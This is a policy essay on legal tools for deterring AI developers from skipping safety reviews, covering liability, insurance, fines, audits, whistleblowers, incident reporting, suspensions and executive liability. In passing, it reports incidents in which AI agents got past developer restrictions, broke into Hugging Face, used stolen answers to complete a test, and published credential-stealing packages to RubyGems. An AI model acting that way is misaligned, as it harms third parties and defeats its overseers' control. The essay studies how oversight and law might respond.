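American law presents two obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which Weil thinks most victims of AI couldn't prove. It might be easier to prove in the review example, where the developer deliberately skipped a required review.

The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the review example is 85 times the compensation, and the one in Weil's drug trial example is 200 times. If a court capped punitive damages at nine times the compensation, the developer in the review example would pay $900 million for one in ten of the reviews it skipped. Its expected punitive damages would be $90 million per skipped review, far less than its $500 million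 gain.

Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the company's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm must be to the person suing, and that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuries to others. The damages Weil proposes depend mostly on a catastrophe that would hurt people other than the one suing.

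Weil would prefer a statute to a slow series of court decisions, since developers could then know in advance what they would owe. A statute could remove the requirement of recklessness, but not a constitutional limit. A legislature might do better to make the extra payment a civil penalty that goes to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### Estimating a catastrophe that hasn't happened

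A small error in the estimated risk greatly changes the award. If the jury in the review example put the added chance of the $200 billion accident at 0.1 percent instead of 0.5, it would award $1.7 billion, and the developer would expect to pay $170 million for skipping the review. If the jury put it at 2.5 percent, it would award $42.5 billion and bankrupt the developer.

Weil suggests estimating N by testing the model. For each way a catastrophe could happen, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is able to cause it and the chance that the model would do so if able. They would multiply the two chances and the harm together, then add up the results. The total would be a minimum, since the model might cause a catastrophe in a way nobody had thought of.

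Weil replies to sceptics that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury can make a better one than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. His first point is convincing. A regulator deciding whether a six-week review is worthwhile needs the same estimate, though it doesn't have to turn it into an exact sum of money. His second point is weaker, because he also says that the accident shouldn't change the estimated probabilities. The jury has to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the release, so the accident can only help evaluators decide which dangers to examine.

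### Proof, open models and careful developers

Under strict liability, victims of an escaped model would not have to prove, as they would under negligence, that the developer should have done the six-week review and that the review would have prevented the escape. Weil thinks victims will often be unable to prove the second point because AI models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax this requirement when a company has clearly been careless and its carelessness made that kind of accident more likely.

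Victims still have to prove that a particular model did the damage, which can be very difficult with open-weight models. Ramakrishnan points out that a company offering a model through its own servers can keep records of how people use it, while a hacker can run a downloaded copy in private. Strict liability may therefore reward a developer for choosing the riskier way to release a model, whereas under negligence a court could treat that choice as careless.

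If victims do prove their case, strict liability could discourage useful open models. Ramakrishnan thinks releasing a model that is good at hacking might sometimes help defenders more than attackers, yet the developer would pay for every attack and get nothing for the attacks it helped to stop. Weil answers that governments can reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. He admits that if a developer publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a rival rushes out a dangerous product in response, the victims can't plausibly sue the first developer.

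Careful developers also have to pay under strict liability. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) describes a version of this problem in product liability law. A safety measure has a goal such as "do not crash", so any crash could count as a malfunction, even an unavoidable one. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

Weil regards the payments as useful. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, so a developer that follows every established practice may still create a serious risk. Making it pay gives it a reason to look for better methods or wait. Careful developers would also pay less often if their precautions worked. In a race, though, even small payments for unavoidable accidents could matter to a developer whose less careful rival is judgment-proof, because the public bears most of the losses that rival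 causes.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could act before a warning shot by requiring every frontier developer to own enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. The developer in the review example gains $650 million by skipping the review, not counting accidents, so it would need more than $130 billion in assets before the expected loss outweighed that gain. The requirement would have to exceed $190 billion to make it review even when its rival skips. Only a few technology giants could meet such a requirement. Shavell warned in 2005 that minimum asset requirements can keep out companies whose work is worth more than the harm it risks.

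Smaller developers can meet a compulsory insurance requirement because an insurer promises the money in exchange for a premium. Weil proposes requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under this proposal, a developer couldn't release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors put up the money. An insurer can inspect a developer's precautions and charge more if they are poor. But if the insurer can't tell how careful developers are, insurance may make them less careful, since the insurer pays for damage they would otherwise have paid for.

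Commercial insurance is also too small for the worst accidents. Trout puts its upper limit at about $20 billion for one company. If the developer in the review example bought that much cover on top of its own $30 billion, skipping the review would add $100 million to the insurer's expected losses. The insurer could raise the premium by $100 million, and the developer would still come out $400 million ahead. The insurer could instead refuse to cover an unreviewed model, but then it might lose the customer to a less strict insurer.

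This is a good argument for Trout's proposal for a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, preferably a mutual, which the developers would own together. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist on their reviews. Trout would also forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a captive, an insurance company of their own.

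The state could insure the rest. Trout suggests that it charge premiums for disasters too large for private insurers, which would work much like a tax on risk. In the review example, the state's extra premium for an unreviewed model would be $750 million. Together with the private insurer's extra $100 million, that makes up the missing $850 million. The developer would pay before any accident, so the state wouldn't have to wait for a warning shot, but it would need the same uncertain estimate of the risk as a jury.

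The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry liability insurance and caps what they owe after an accident. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends a similar system for AI, with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap set well above what developers could pay themselves. The cap keeps the risk insurable. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring developers, who would ignore any harm above it. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful AI safe.

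### Safety rules instead of liability

In 1984 Shavell compared liability with safety rules that the state enforces before anyone gets hurt. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks, because it lets companies choose the precautions, while rules work better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or victims might not sue. Both sets of conditions apply to frontier AI, and Shavell found that using rules and liability together is generally best.

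Weil wants to rely mainly on liability. He accepts that rules are good at enforcing well-established precautions, but says they give companies little reason to look for new ones. Ramakrishnan would rely more on rules because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own models. A test that reveals a danger creates a record that victims can later use in court. He wants public bodies or neutral experts to check that developers run the tests.

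The containment review suits a rule because a regulator can describe it and check whether a developer has done it. A rule can also secure precautions that damages can't. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer saves $145 million by choosing the basic measures over the comprehensive ones. Under strict liability, the basic measures leave it with a 1 percent chance of losing its $5 billion, which isn't enough to change its choice. If a rule required the comprehensive measures and the fine could take everything the developer owned, about a 3 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

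## Raising the chance that a breach is found

A regulator that finds more breaches can deter them with smaller fines. The table shows how large the fine must be in the review example at different detection probabilities. The last column uses the $800 million threshold for a developer that expects its rival to skip too.

| Detection probability | Fine needed if the rival reviews | Fine needed if the rival skips |
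| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $1.6 billion |

Raising the chance of detection lowers the necessary fine most when that chance is low. With a careful rival, an increase from 5 to 10 percent cuts the fine by $5 billion, while an increase from 50 to 55 percent cuts it by only about $90 million. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that governments can't deter companies at all unless they reliably detect and punish most offenders.

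### Where breaches stay hidden

A skipped review has no victim unless the model escapes, so nobody outside the company has a reason to complain. The evidence is in test logs and internal messages.

Developers also use their models internally before anyone else can examine them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones most of the time, and say the internal models may run with fewer safeguards. Outsiders who do see the tests see them on the company's terms. According to Mission Local, OpenAI gave a group of investigators access after the July attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. A court would need to know this to decide whether a developer was careless.

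Sometimes the company doesn't know about the breach either. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reports. Slabe recounts that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed.

In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission still had no overall picture, partly because companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Its AI Office, which supervises compliance with the AI Act, had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Her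 statement shows that the authorities miss some incidents, but nobody knows what share, because the ones that remain hidden can't be counted. The one-in-ten figure in the review example is an assumption.

### When a company has reason not to look

Companies can help find more breaches by looking for their own, but Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that liability can discourage them from doing so. Monitoring deters some staff from breaking the rules, but it also produces evidence of the breaches that still happen, and the company has to pay for those.

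Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's employees skip ten small containment checks a year without telling the board, that the authorities find one in ten, and that the company pays $100 million for each one found. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the company installed a system that records every test, fewer employees would take the risk. The number of skipped checks might fall to five, but the authorities might use the records to find 40 percent of them. The company would then expect to pay $200 million a year, twice as much as before, even though there were half as many breaches. A larger fine makes this problem worse. If the fine were $200 million for each skipped check found, installing the system would add $200 million a year to the company's expected fines instead of $100 million.

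*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends a high penalty, reduced for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. Here, the fine for each skipped check that is found would have to drop below $50 million for companies with the recording system, or the system would add to their total fines. With a fine just under $50 million, the average cost of skipping a check would still rise from $10 million to almost $20 million, because the authorities would find so many more. Arlen and Kraakman would still impose a substantial fine on even the most diligent company, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that it doesn't profit from activities that cause more harm than they are worth.

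The United States has tried such reductions since 1991, when its Sentencing Guidelines began to lower fines for companies that had compliance programmes, reported their own crimes or cooperated. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, calculates that the reductions are too small to offset the higher chance of punishment that these steps bring. The reductions are smallest, in percentage terms, for large companies whose managers took part in the crime, as in the review example. She also notes that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which fits her argument but could have other explanations.

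California's SB 53 gives developers a similar reason to look less hard. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But the law lets them choose which assessments to do, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company gains nothing from staying ignorant. A regulator can more easily check for such procedures than find the incidents themselves.

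### A lower fine for a company that reports itself

The managers in the review example already know about the breach, so they only have to decide whether to report it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses schemes that persuade offenders to come forward. A company that reports its breach pays the regulator slightly less than it would expect to pay if it kept quiet.

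The reduced payment for reporting a breach must also exceed the gain from the breach, or it won't deter developers. With a $5.1 billion fine and a one-in-ten chance of detection, keeping quiet costs a developer $510 million on average. If reporting costs $505 million, the developer is better off reporting, but it still loses money by skipping the review.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authorities save the expense of finding companies that report their own breaches, and that those companies face a certain payment instead of an uncertain one. If the model is dangerous, the regulator may also learn of the skipped review in time to order one. A developer that had calculated correctly wouldn't have skipped the review, so the scheme is mainly useful when managers misjudged the gain or staff skipped the review without permission.

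Self-reporting can't make up for a small fine, because no company will pay more to confess than it expects to lose by keeping quiet. If the developer faced the European maximum fine of $600 million and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it would report itself only if doing so cost less than $60 million, a fraction of its gain.

The $505 million offer also has to end soon after the developer learns of the breach, and certainly before the press does. Suppose the offer never expires, and half the time that the authorities are going to find the breach, the developer gets a warning first, perhaps from a journalist's questions. It can keep quiet and report only if warned. It then has a 5 percent chance of paying $5.1 billion and a 5 percent chance of paying $505 million, for an average of about $280 million, which makes skipping the review profitable again.

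Recent American policies are far more generous. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), by the finance professors Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer and the law professor Nathan Atkinson, describes a new leniency programme for financial crimes, run by federal prosecutors in Manhattan. A company that reports itself and cooperates avoids prosecution and financial penalties, even if the misconduct has already been in the news. The three professors argue that such leniency can make misconduct more profitable, because companies take it into account when deciding whether to break the law. They would rather require monitoring, audited reports and whistleblower programmes, which raise detection without reducing the fine.

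Their objection is decisive against full forgiveness, since the developer in the review example could skip the review, confess and keep the $500 million. It is much weaker against Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, which reduces the expected cost of a breach by only $5 million. A moderate discount may even deter managers from committing a breach. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a model in which lowering sanctions for companies that report themselves can at first make crime by managers less likely, but makes it more likely if the reduction goes too far.

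### Leniency for the first to confess

Antitrust authorities in the United States and the EU use a stronger version of leniency. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape punishment entirely, while members that come forward later can at best get a lower fine. Since any member could confess at any time, each has a reason to do so before the others.

The developer in the review example broke the rule alone, so there is no accomplice who might report it first. The method might work better when several developers have the same fault, for example because they all used the same badly sealed test environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement. Neither had been promised leniency. A regulator could reduce the penalty for the first developer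 that reports a shared fault, then ask the others whether they have it too. But if the first one paid nothing, each developer could use the flawed environment and hope to be the first to confess.

### Incident reports

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with identical definitions of a "critical safety incident".

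Arnold and Llerena concluded in a July 2026 analysis, first published by the legal site Lawfare, that these laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

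Each of those conditions is open to argument. OpenAI's models got past restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which might count as deception or just as using every available means to finish the task. This happened during a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage and hurt nobody. They add that a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows a higher risk until someone has investigated it, though finding that out is the purpose of the report. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

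OpenAI's response supports their reading. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. That would probably cover the July attack, but not a model that escaped without accessing anyone else's data.

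The Institute for Law & AI, where Arnold works, would go further and require developers to report every time a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no harm results. Engineers can observe these events, so the developer wouldn't have to judge the risk of catastrophe first. The institute also wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to demand records and testimony. At present a developer only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description.

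The EU's duty is broader in practice but legally uncertain. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The institute says that "property" appears to mean physical objects, so a break-in that only affects computers might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act may also not apply if none of the models involved has ever been on the EU market. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

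The AI Office can question companies without waiting for reports. The cash.ch article *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* says the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies by October.

Even if developers reported every incident, the regulator would miss most breaches like the one in the review example. If one skipped review in a hundred leads to an escape, incident reports can reveal only that one. To find the other 99, the regulator needs someone to check whether the developer did the reviews.

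### Audits and outside testers

An auditor can compare a developer's promises with its records. If the auditor examined half of a developer's releases, chosen at random, and always recognised a skipped review, the detection probability would be at least 50 percent and a $1 billion fine would be enough. The developer must not know in advance which releases the auditor will choose, or it will do the review only for those.

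Of the three states discussed here, only Illinois has set a date for compulsory audits, which start in 2028. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not include that duty. One difficulty is finding auditors. A California bill would require the state to enrol AI auditors and publish a list of them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that this is meant to make reliable auditors available if the law requires audits later. Virkkunen says the EU already requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Those tests may reveal that a model is dangerous, but not necessarily that its developer skipped a review.

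An auditor that depends on the developer for future work may be reluctant to find fault. The law can reduce this problem by letting the regulator choose the auditor or by punishing auditors who overlook obvious breaches. In Illinois, the low maximum fine is a bigger limitation for now. Even if an audit found every skipped review, the developer in the review example would be fined only $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, though it might also lose customers or investors.

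### Whistleblower protection and rewards

Employees often know about a breach long before an auditor arrives. Suppose that 20 people know about the skipped review and that each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If every report led to a penalty, a fine of about $780 million would be enough. If fear of losing their jobs cut each person's chance of reporting to 1 percent, the chance that at least one of them reports would fall to 18 percent, and the fine would have to exceed $2.7 billion. In practice colleagues influence each other, so the chances aren't independent, but a little more protection for people who report could still make a breach much more likely to be found.

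Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call whistleblower protection a light-touch way for governments to learn about risks. According to National Law Review, SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and lets those employees sue. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had skipped the review to meet a launch date might not qualify. Connecticut has also adopted protections for AI whistleblowers, Tam notes, and the EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

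SB 53 doesn't pay people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. On a $1 billion fine, that would be at least $100 million, enough to make up for a lost career. On SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, it would be at most $300,000, and an employee of a frontier developer may hold shares worth far more. A reward based on the fine therefore works badly where the fine is small, and a legislature that wanted to offer a reward would have to set a fixed amount. Rewards can also tempt employees to report a missed review straight to the regulator without telling managers who could still have carried it out.

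### Whether penalties will end voluntary disclosure

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on the company's own count of how often it lost control of its agents. Other developers might conclude that they should count less carefully or publish less. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

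Penalties could greatly reduce detection if they stopped developers from disclosing breaches voluntarily. Suppose the authorities find 10 percent of breaches themselves and learn of another 40 percent from these disclosures. Without the disclosures, detection would fall from 50 to 10 percent, and the fine needed in the review example would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion.

Defenders of penalties can reply that voluntary disclosure is less dependable than it looks. OpenAI announced its part in the July attack five days after Hugging Face made the attack public, and it left the RubyGems incident out of its reports to the AI Office. A developer may also stop disclosing for competitive reasons, even if nobody fines it. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for silence, depends less on goodwill. And a company that expects a smaller penalty if it reports has a reason to disclose that it wouldn't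 have without penalties.

I find that reply convincing only where the authorities have other ways of finding out.

If only the developer could ever discover a breach, it would face no penalty for keeping quiet, and no discount for self-reporting would persuade it to pay. Audits and whistleblowers therefore encourage self-reporting as well as exposing breaches directly.

Regulators can also reduce the risk companies take when they report incidents. The Commission's template states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, though a regulator can't penalise a company it can't identify. The Institute for Law & AI raises the possibility of a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions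 if they report.

A safe harbour that covered the skipped review would let the developer in the review example report it and keep its $500 million. Under a narrower safe harbour that covered only the incident, a developer that promptly reported an escape would pay no fine for the escape but would still pay the reduced fine of $505 million for skipping the review.

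## Choosing the form: fines, suspensions or executive liability

In most of the calculations so far, the penalty is a single sum of money. A legislature can also make the fine grow every day, take back the profit, suspend the model, or punish the executives who chose to skip a safety step.

| Form | What it takes away | Who bears it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single fine | Money | Shareholders | The amount is too low, or the company can't pay |
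| Daily fine | Money for each day of the breach | Shareholders | The breach earns more per day than the fine costs |
| Disgorgement | Profit from the breach | Shareholders | The court underestimates the profit, or nobody finds the breach |
| Suspension order | Time, and with it the lead | Shareholders and customers | The order comes too late, or the government misuses it |
| Executive liability | A manager's pay, career or freedom | The manager | Nobody is clearly responsible, or the company covers the cost |

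### Daily fines

A daily fine gives a developer a reason to end a breach quickly. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to $20 million for each day that it disobeys an emergency order. Over the six weeks of the review example, the maximum fines would total $84 million and $840 million. The bill doesn't require containment reviews, so this only compares the amounts.

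The developer gains about $12 million a day by skipping the review if its rival is careful, and $19 million a day if its rival skips too. A fine of $2 million a day is too small even when detection is certain, while $20 million a day is enough whether or not the rival skips. Detection should be close to certain for the larger fine, because the bill requires the department to check compliance by audit, remote data or inspection.

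Another House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would allow penalties of $1 million a day for each ordinary violation and $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Since $10 million is less than the developer's daily gain, a developer that cared only about money would keep selling the model. But a court could also order the company to comply, and anyone who wilfully broke that order, or directed someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years.

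The total also depends on when the breach legally ends. If it continues until the developer does the review, and the authorities find out after a year, a fine of $2 million a day adds up to $730 million. If it ends on the day the review would have finished, the total stays at $84 million no matter when the authorities find out. A statute should specify when the breach ends.

All these amounts are maximums. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consider the company's culpability, its efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. A US Senate bill from 2025 instead set a minimum of $1 million a day. A minimum stops a lenient judge from reducing the fine to almost nothing, but it also limits leniency towards a company that made an honest mistake.

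### Taking back the profit

Disgorgement takes away the gain itself. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a case about investment fraud, the US Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could recover a wrongdoer's profits, minus legitimate business expenses, generally for the benefit of victims. In securities cases, the regulator gives a reasonable estimate of the profit that the breach caused, and the defendant then has to show that the estimate is wrong. This rule would suit AI cases because the developer holds the sales records.

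In the review example, a court would count the $600 million in profit that the early release added through earlier sales and customers who would otherwise have gone to the rival, though the developer might not have earned all of it yet. The court could also count the $50 million saved on the review. If no accident had happened, the court would have no reason to deduct the $150 million of expected accident losses, so it would take $650 million. Skipping the review would then be unprofitable if the probability of detection were above 77 percent. If the law allowed the court to take three times the profit, a probability of 26 percent would be enough.

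Disgorgement works badly when both companies skip the review. Neither gets ahead, so their accounts show only the $50 million each saved by skipping it. Each company also avoided the $900 million loss it would have suffered if it alone had done the review, but this larger benefit doesn't appear in the accounts.

Regulators have sometimes made companies give up the technology itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on photos from users it had misled. That remedy fits a model built from something the company had no right to use. In the review example, the developer could lawfully have sold the same model six weeks later, so deleting it would take away far more than the developer gained from the breach.

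### Taking back the lead

A suspension order takes back time. If a developer releases a model six weeks early, six weeks off the market cancel the lead, and nobody has to estimate what the lead was worth. The order has to be longer if the authorities find only some breaches. On average, the developer gains no time when

detection probability × length of suspension = length of the lead.

At a detection probability of 50 percent, a suspension must last twelve weeks to cancel a six-week lead on average. A developer that isn't caught stays six weeks ahead, while one that is caught ends up six weeks behind. In the two-firm calculation, falling six weeks behind costs $900 million, and getting six weeks ahead brings in $600 million. If those amounts grow evenly with time, a suspension of about nine weeks would be enough to make skipping unprofitable. But at a detection probability of 10 percent,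 cancelling the lead would take 60 weeks, which might ruin the company, so a judge would be reluctant to impose it.

The order also has to cover more than sales, because otherwise the developer's engineers can go on using the model to build the next one. Orders under the FRONTIER Act could stop development and internal use too, and would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Even then, if the authorities suspended both companies in the review example for the same length of time, neither would fall behind the other.

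The FRONTIER Act's orders are meant to remove a danger, which limits their value as a deterrent. The Secretary of Commerce would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. A developer that had skipped the review could complete it during the suspension and return to the market after six weeks. At a 50 percent chance of detection, it would keep half its lead on average, worth $300 million, and still gain from having skipped the review. A twelve-week order would need a law that allows suspension as a punishment.

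Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market as well as fine its provider, Stan reports. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request up to the same limit of 3 percent of turnover. The restriction applies only in the EU, so the developer can keep training and selling the model elsewhere.

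### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take two AI models off the market within hours. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. After reports that users could get around the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from both models. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

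This was a security order, not a punishment for breaking a rule. According to the Mondaq analysis, Anthropic had let the government preview the model and cooperated to reduce its risks. Other developers could therefore learn little from the order about which conduct to avoid. But the order is good evidence that a government can stop a model while its developer's lead still matters, whereas a court case over a fine may take years.

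The directive also hurt customers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, is challenging it in court and alleges that losing access significantly harmed its business. A narrower order would do less damage. In the review example, the regulator could suspend the new model and leave the older ones on sale, so customers would lose only the improvement. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version. If hospitals or banks depended on a developer's latest model and had no such fallback, suspending the developer could become almost impossible.

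### Mistakes and political misuse

A court can refund a mistaken fine with interest, but it can't restore the time a developer loses to a mistaken suspension. Based on the two-firm figures, a twelve-week suspension would cost a developer that had actually done its review about $1.8 billion.

Punishing developers that complied also weakens deterrence. Suppose the authorities suspend half the developers that skip a review and mistakenly suspend a tenth of those that carry one out. Doing the review then reduces the chance of suspension by only 40 percentage points, so a suspension must last 15 weeks instead of 12 to cancel the six-week lead. The same error rates would raise the necessary fine from $1 billion to $1.25 billion.

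A government could also use suspensions against a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government used its models. Anthropic won a preliminary court victory on 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and called the government's conduct retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The case was still going on in the summer.

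The FRONTIER Act contains protections against misuse. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and a final order would need written findings. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. But a provisional order could last up to 45 days, which is longer than the whole lead in the review example. Apart from some constitutional claims, no court could review it until the Secretary had issued a final order, so a mistaken or malicious order could harm the developer before a judge reviewed it.

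Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a slower procedure, since it would be subject to the law and has already had to disable two of its models because of a government order. Its proposal is still sensible for suspensions meant to punish a past breach, because those can wait a few days for a judge, whereas an emergency may not leave time for a hearing.

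### Punishing executives

A fine on the company reduces the value of its shares, but the executive who cancelled the review may have taken her bonus and left by then. Executive liability penalizes her directly. Suppose she owns 2 percent of the developer in the review example (an invented figure), so her share of the $500 million gain is $10 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a personal penalty would have to be as bad for her as losing more than $100 million to outweigh that gain, while a fine on the company would have to exceed $5 billion. Few managers could pay $100 million, but many might consider a prison sentence or a lifetime ban from the industry at least as bad.

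American courts can already convict executives of some offences they didn't commit themselves. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two company heads under food and drug law, in *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). Park ran a supermarket chain that stored food in a rodent-infested warehouse, and he was fined only $250. As Slabe explains, the Park doctrine lets courts convict an officer who neither took part in the offence nor knew about it, unless he shows that he was powerless to prevent it. To apply the doctrine to skipped safety reviews, Congress would have to create a similar offence for AI.

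Since 2016, British regulators have had to approve each senior manager at a bank, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped this before the regime began. A manager whose reckless decision makes a bank fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

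The written statements would be useful at a frontier developer, where several teams share the decisions that lead to a release. If the law required each company to name one executive who must approve every containment review, that executive couldn't later say it was somebody else's job. The regulator would also have to check that the executive had the authority to delay a release. Otherwise the company could name a junior manager to take the blame.

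Clawback, in which the company takes back a bonus it has already paid, is a milder sanction. In 2015 the Bank of England began requiring banks to make bonuses recoverable for at least seven years. On its own, clawback has the same weakness as disgorgement. Taking back a $3 million bonus one time in ten costs the executive only $300,000 on average. The company can put more at stake by paying much of her salary in shares that she receives years later and forfeits if a serious breach comes to light.

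A company may also promise to pay its executives' fines. If the fine is $100 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the promise costs the company $10 million on average, far less than a $500 million gain from the violation. The law therefore has to forbid such promises. A company can't serve an executive's prison sentence, but it can pay people more to take the risk. Harsh personal penalties might also drive careful people out of safety jobs, especially if they expect courts to punish honest mistakes.

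Some members of Congress want penalties to extend beyond senior managers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's plan for criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The plan would cover an engineer who disabled a safeguard, but perhaps not an executive whose deadline pressured the engineer to do it.

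### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

When an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, there may be no guilty employee to convict. Slabe therefore proposes a corporate offence. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system, but not that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment includes internal use, so the offence could apply if a system escaped during testing.

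The company then has a defence if it proves it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe took this structure from Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in which a large organisation has to prove it had reasonable procedures. He argues that the company should have to prove its precautions because it holds the evidence. A court could also put a convicted company on probation and supervise its compliance programme, or order it to withdraw a model.

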